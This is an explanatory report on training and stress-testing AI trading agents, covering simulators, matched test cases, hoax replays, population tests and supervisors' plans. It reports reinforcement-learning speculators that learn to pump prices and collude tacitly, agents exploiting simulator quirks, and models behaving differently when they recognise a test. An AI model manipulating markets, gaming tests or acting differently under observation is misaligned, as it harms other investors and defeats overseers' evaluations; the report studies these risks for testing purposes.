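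None of these studies trains an agent to estimate the probability of an external event. Someone may well have done so, since the literature is large and trading firms have little reason to publish such work. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and groups the agents' tasks into finding trading signals, choosing portfolios and controlling risk. The review has no separate category for judging causes, though that could help with all three tasks.

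### Speculators that exploit trend followers

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study trading algorithms that learn to profit from agents that react to prices. Knowledge at Wharton covered the work in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026). In their simulated market, informed speculators trade alongside investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators use reinforcement learning and can plan for how today's trades will change tomorrow's prices.

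Suppose good news raises the drug company's fundamental value from $100 to $102. The speculators buy together and push the price to $104. Trend followers buy because the price is rising, which pushes it to $107. The speculators then sell to the trend followers, and the price returns to $102. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Such a scheme is hard to keep going because each speculator gains by selling before the others. The algorithms still learned to coordinate without communicating, by responding to price levels that suggested someone had broken the pattern. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) reports that they settled on these destabilising strategies when trend following was strong.

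An agent that treats a rising price as evidence of good news is a trend follower. If its training population contains only traders with fixed rules, it will never meet an opponent that profits from this inference. The speculators also create cases in which an agent can correctly detect an event and still lose money. In the example the news was real, but an agent that bought at $107 would lose $5 a share, so the training episode should require the agent to judge how much the event is worth as well as whether it happened. The speculators should keep learning during training, because an agent could memorise the habits of a fixed opponent. The penalty for making price moves larger matters here too, because a learner rewarded only for profit might join the speculators.

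It's less clear how common such speculators would be in real markets. Goldstein argues results from simulations should carry over well because algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know they are in an experiment. But an algorithm's behaviour also depends on the market it learned in. The simulated speculators could practise against the same trend followers until their strategy worked, whereas real trend followers run out of money or change their rules.

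### What agents may learn instead

An agent can score well in a simulator by learning the simulator's quirks. Cheridito and colleagues kept prices between 50% and 150% of fundamental value to keep the calculations stable. When agents could learn more flexible strategies, prices in some set-ups fell to the lower limit whether they had started too high or too low. An agent trained there to judge causes might just learn that a price stuck at 450 cents means a fundamental value of 900. In CrashGym the large sale always comes at step 8, so an agent trained on it could recognise the shock by counting steps. Designers can remove the clues they notice by varying times, limits and rules between episodes.

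Simulators that learn from real order messages, much as language models learn from text, have less obvious faults. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five of them by adding a series of buy or sell orders. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, price impact was 4 to 17 times as strong as in real markets. In real markets, the price reverses a third to a half of its move after a large order ends, but none of the models reproduced this reversal convincingly for any of the five stocks tested. The models that best imitated ordinary messages did not consistently have the most realistic price impact.

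Such errors would make an agent misjudge causes. In the earlier E-mini example, the price fell 4 basis points after the agent sold 2,000 contracts, and its own sale explained about 1.6 of them. An agent that learned to expect four times the true impact would expect its sale to lower the price by 6.4 basis points, more than the entire fall. It would conclude that nothing else had happened and could miss real news.

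An agent can also learn from a simulator that every fall reverses. If fundamental value always drifts back to the same average, the price will eventually recover even after a real event. An agent that buys after every fall will do well in training and then, once deployed, keep buying shares in a company whose main drug has failed. An agent would learn the same habit in CrashGym, where fundamental value is constant. Training therefore needs to include permanent losses, including cases like a bank run, in which the cascade itself destroys value.

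The last danger is training many agents alike. An agent that was the only learner in its simulator may have correctly learned that a burst of selling often means bad news. If a broker then gives a copy to 100,000 customers, much of the selling each copy sees will come from the other copies. Adding increasing numbers of copies to the simulated market during training would let the agent learn that agreement among them is weak evidence of bad news.

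Agents that are not copies of one another can still make the same errors, because the same learning method can give them the same bias. In earlier simulations, described in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), speculators learned to trade less aggressively than competition would normally force them to. Goldstein explains that in noisy markets, the algorithms gave up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses and did not try it often enough to discover that it was profitable. He calls this flaw in learning "artificial stupidity". Agents trained to judge causes could develop a shared bias in the same way, for example by learning to ignore unconfirmed reports after a run of false ones. If developers all trained their agents on the same public simulator, the agents would also pick up its faults.

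## Testing a single agent and a population of agents

An agent that has learned a simulator's faults will still score well if its developer tests it in the same simulator. The developer should therefore test it in a different simulator, with different rules for how prices move. An agent that does well alone can still cause harm when many copies of it trade in one market, so it needs a second test under those conditions.

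### Testing one agent with matched cases

Each test case has two versions. In one, the price falls because the regulator has rejected the company's drug. In the other, nothing has happened to the company, and the price falls because of a chance sale and other traders' reactions. Both versions have the same company, time of day, other traders and random draws. The tester adjusts the size of the chance sale until the price falls equally far in both, because otherwise an agent could score well by calling every large fall real.

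The versions still have to differ in their evidence, or no agent could tell them apart. The version with a real rejection might include a notice on the regulator's website, a second report by a different journalist, and sales too close together to be reactions to one another. The other might include a false report, several copies of it, and bids that disappear as trading grows.

A tester could run the cases as follows:

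1. Generate 200 pairs, shuffle the 400 cases, and clear the agent's memory before each one.
2. Let the simulated market keep running while the agent thinks, and give the agent the same kinds of data and search tools that it will have in use.
3. Ask the agent every ten seconds for the probability that an event has changed the share's value, and record its orders.
4. Compare the answers with the simulator's record of what happened.
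5. Repeat some pairs after removing every difference in the evidence. An agent that can still tell the versions apart has found a clue that the tester left by mistake.

The agent raises an alarm when its probability passes 38%, the level at which selling was worthwhile in the earlier example. A missed event is a real event with no alarm within four minutes, and a false alarm is an alarm when nothing happened. Delay is the time from the first sharp move to the alarm. These results for two agents are invented:

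| Measure (invented results) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of 200 | 20 (10%) | 70 (35%) |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Calibration: share of real events among cases rated about 80% likely | 60% | 78% |
| Median delay when the agent detected a real event | 20 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Pairs in which the real event got the higher probability | 172 (86%) | 176 (88%) |

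The last row shows that Agents A and B are about equally good at telling the two versions apart, even though A looks alert and B looks cautious. The main difference is that A's probabilities are too high. Its developer should correct them before spending money on retraining, though A would then raise alarms later and miss more events.

Which agent is better as it stands depends on the market it will trade in. In the earlier example, holding through a real rejection cost $8 a share and selling for no reason cost $5. At those costs, A's errors in this test averaged $1.40 per case and B's averaged $1.65. If only 5% of such falls were real, A's errors would average $1.94 and B's about $0.62. This calculation gives late and early alarms the same value, which favours B.

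With 200 cases, B's true rate of false alarms could easily be from 7% to 15%. Giving the agent each case three times would show how much its answers vary, but the sample would still be only 200 different cases.

Pausing the market while the agent computes a decision would hide most of the delay. TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision in the fastest configuration that Wang and Saxena timed, so it would have missed this test's deadline for raising an alarm, however accurate its decisions were.

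### Why famous hoaxes test memory

Real hoaxes are useful test cases because the right answer is known, but that answer may also be in the model's training data. When Wang and Saxena gave Gemini the 2013 AP tweet in its original wording, it sold in 28% of its decisions. In 98 of the 116 answers in which it did not sell, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96% of its decisions.

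A tester who used only the original tweet would have concluded that Gemini is fairly good at resisting false reports. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since Obama left office in 2017 and a model could reject the tweet as out of date. Neither remembering a hoax nor noticing that it is out of date would help against a new one, so famous hoaxes test memory unless the tester alters them.

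The same doubt applies to the Eli Lilly tweet, which Wang and Saxena replayed word for word under the company's real ticker symbol. Luna and DeepSeek may have done well on it because their training data included the hoax.

A tester can change the names, places, dates and amounts in a hoax while keeping its source and structure, then test the model on both versions. A large gap between the results suggests that the model recognised the original. Price records need similar changes, because a model may recognise the minute-by-minute prices of 6 May 2010. Multiplying every price by a constant and changing the name of the contract would remove the most obvious clues.

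The test also needs true reports, altered in the same way. All four stories that Wang and Saxena replayed were hoaxes, so an agent that ignored all news would have scored perfectly.

### Measuring the damage that a population adds

To test a population of agents, the tester first applies a shock, such as a large sale, to a market that contains none of them and records the deepest fall. The tester then repeats the shock with 100 agents, 200, 400 and so on. The difference between each result and the first is the damage the agents add.

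Each run has a seed, a number that determines all its random draws. Wang and Saxena used the same 50 seeds for every number of agents, so runs with the same seed had the same noise and shock. Suppose the price falls 2.1% without agents and 6.2% with them under one seed, and 3.0% and 7.2% under another. The falls differ by about a percentage point between seeds, but the agents add 4.1 points under the first seed and 4.2 under the second. Comparing runs with the same seed makes the agents' effect much easier to see.

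A tester should repeat the comparison in markets with different rules, because nobody knows exactly how many buyers a real crash would attract. The table shows some of the 15 settings that Wang and Saxena tried with DeepSeek agents. They used 30 seeds for most of these checks, so a few figures differ slightly from their main results.

| Setting | Headline runs that crashed, 200 agents | Fall from sell program, no agents / 400 agents | Fall in outside crash, no agents / 400 agents |
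|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 93% | 2.6% / 6.6% | 9.2% / 17.3% |
| Half the buying by value traders | 100% | 5.1% / 18.0% | 18.4% / 31.6% |
| Twice the buying by value traders | 0% | 1.3% / 2.2% | 4.6% / 8.6% |
| Price impact stays constant under stress | 0% | 2.6% / 4.3% | 9.2% / 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 2.6% / 6.6% | 9.2% / 17.3% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 2.6% / 7.9% | 9.2% / 14.1% |

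The second row shows why every setting needs its own baseline. With half the usual buying, the sell program lowers the price by 5.1% even without agents, which counts as a flash crash in this study. A tester who only counted crashes would report a crash both with and without the agents, and would miss the 12.9 percentage points the agents added to the drop.

Some results were more sensitive to these changes than others. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run of all six settings, and the agents deepened the outside crash by at least 3.5 points in all 15. They deepened the fall from the smaller sell program by 12.9 points with half the usual buying but by only 0.9 points with twice the usual buying, so that result depends heavily on how many buyers the market has.

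### How far to trust the simulated decisions

Most of these runs used measured rates of buying and selling instead of calling a language model, and each rate came from only nine answers. If a model sold in three of the nine, its true selling rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%.

To see how much this mattered, Wang and Saxena drew nine answers at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, for each of 36 market conditions. They built 30 sets of selling rates this way and ran the market with each. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the outside crash reached between 15.8% and 18.1% in the middle 90% of the sets, so sampling error hardly affects that result. But with 300 agents, the share of sell-program runs that ended in a crash ranged from 40% to 100%, so the 94% found with the original answers is far less certain than it looks.

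Redrawing old answers cannot reveal an action that never appeared in them. If all nine answers were "hold", every redrawn set will contain only "hold". Yet a model that sells 28% of the time and otherwise holds would give nine holds in a row about once in 20 attempts. A tester should collect many more answers for the conditions that matter most, such as a steep price fall when the agent is already losing money.

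Wang and Saxena also replaced the measured rates with live decisions by Luna for the ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls to the model. Each agent saw prices that the other agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the measured rates.

This check supports the headline result, but it covers the easier case, because Luna sells on the headline at most prices and slightly wrong prices would change its decisions little. The simulated results for falling prices depend on DeepSeek and Gemini, whose decisions vary with the price. A live check of those models in the outside crash would have been more informative.

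The agent's instructions can matter as much as the model. With one standard prompt, Luna agents did not deepen either price shock. Wang and Saxena then divided the agents among five prompts, written for a long-term saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. With this mix, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run and deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. The momentum traders sold as the price fell. A broker that tested Luna with the standard prompt and then let customers write their own would have missed this risk.

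A population test should also measure harm to people who do not own the agents. Wang and Saxena observe that security benchmarks usually score only the agent under attack. They suggest measuring how far the price moves per dollar a compromised agent controls, and found no study that does this in a market where other language-model agents trade.

### Testing the software that will run

A published description is an unreliable guide to the software. Wang and Saxena studied 15 designs, 7 of which have public code. They rated each of those 7 on nine properties, such as whether it limits losses, once from the paper and once from the code. The two ratings agreed in 39 of 63 cases.

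The code was rated better than the paper in 21 cases and worse in 3. Ten of the better ratings arose only because the released software cannot place orders, a protection that disappears as soon as someone connects it to a brokerage account. All three worse ratings belong to QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, neither of which is in the released software. Two other releases include mechanisms that their papers describe, such as FinMem's risk-averse mode, but the programs never use these mechanisms.

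The audit also has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did most of the reading, in three separate runs per release. The runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among independent auditors because all three runs used the same model. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the model also saw the ratings from the papers first, which may have influenced its answers. They used fixed searches of the code to check the most important points, including the lack of any way to place orders, so those results are more reliable.

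A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and data, so the owner needs to repeat the test when any of them changes. Even an accurate description of an agent goes out of date. Twelve of the 15 papers report using a GPT-4 family model, but TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default.

A reliable way to check a safeguard is to try to break it. If the agent is supposed to stop trading after a 3% loss, the tester can give it a position that has lost 4%, instruct it to sell, and see whether an order reaches the simulated exchange. This works even when the tester can't read the code, as with most commercial products.

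A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. In her June speech, Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real life. The owner can check for this by comparing the agent's decisions in the test with those it makes at similar moments in live trading.

### Whether simulated traders resemble real ones

Li and colleagues, who found that only one of four models responded to an instruction to follow the majority, also tested three other tendencies. For each tendency, they compared agents told to show it with agents given no such instruction. They checked whether the instructed agents' switching between trading on company accounts and trading on price patterns was closer to what theories of investor behaviour predict.

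| Tendency | Predicted behaviour | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the same style after losses | 4 of 4 |
| Herding | Move to the more popular style | 1 of 4 |
| Chasing performance | Move to the style that has earned more | 1 of 4 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Move to company accounts when price and value diverge | 0 of 4 |

The last row matters most for simulated crashes. Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that traders who follow price patterns amplify booms and busts, while those who study company accounts steady the price. If simulated traders don't turn to company accounts when shares become very cheap, the market will have too few buyers and prices will probably fall too far.

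However, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which markets of language-model agents often looked "too rational" compared with experiments on people. Such markets would have too few panics, so a tester can't assume that a simulation overstates the risk of them.

The study by Li and colleagues is a limited test of realism. It compares agents with and without an instruction, and includes no human traders. The agents traded at recorded 2024 prices, which their orders could not move. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also well behind current ones.

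If the real traders are language-model agents, the simulated ones should match those agents, including their prompts and tools, rather than people. The rest of the simulated market still has to resemble the people and conventional programs that would buy when the agents sell. In Wang and Saxena's market, one formula represents all of those buyers, and halving the amount they bought deepened the outside crash more than adding 400 agents did.

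### What supervisors are testing

A UK parliamentary committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed in April that stress tests are valuable and said the Bank was working with authorities abroad to simulate when AI trading agents might herd and deepen a crisis.

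In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a project of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that will compare portfolio managers run by language models with managers that follow fixed rules. The fixed-rule managers provide a baseline, much like the agent-free runs. The researchers will look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, they will also study amplification under stress and possible interventions. The poster lists a simulator, a way of running experiments, and observations of how the agents behave as planned results, but no test that a firm would have to pass. In late November, Business Quarter reported that the work was continuing.

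Project Logos concerns how managers divide money among investments, so its findings may apply better to herding over days or weeks than to a crash that ends within minutes.

Breeden said in June that the experiments should show which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding. They could also explore whether agents should have public policy goals in their objectives, and whether markets need a kill switch for faulty AI models. Such goals would be hard to test one agent at a time, because an agent that holds back in a crisis mainly helps other people.

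The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) notes that firms find it difficult to predict what autonomous systems will do and to keep them within limits. Firms might still rely on them more for trading if these systems begin to outperform older models in tests. That is a good reason to run population tests early, because a firm's own tests will usually measure its profits, not the effect of many similar agents.

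The Bank also runs system-wide exercises, in which real firms work out how they would respond to a crisis and then learn how the others responded. The current exercise, on private markets, ends in 2027. The Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI for the next one but has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Members of the Bank's advisory group on AI would rather use simulated exercises to explore how things could fail than forecast specific outcomes, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

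An exercise with real firms would avoid some of the doubts about simulated traders. Each firm should run its trading agent on the scenario and submit the orders the agent produces. If staff instead wrote down what they expected the agent to do, the exercise would repeat the mistake of testing a description of the agent.
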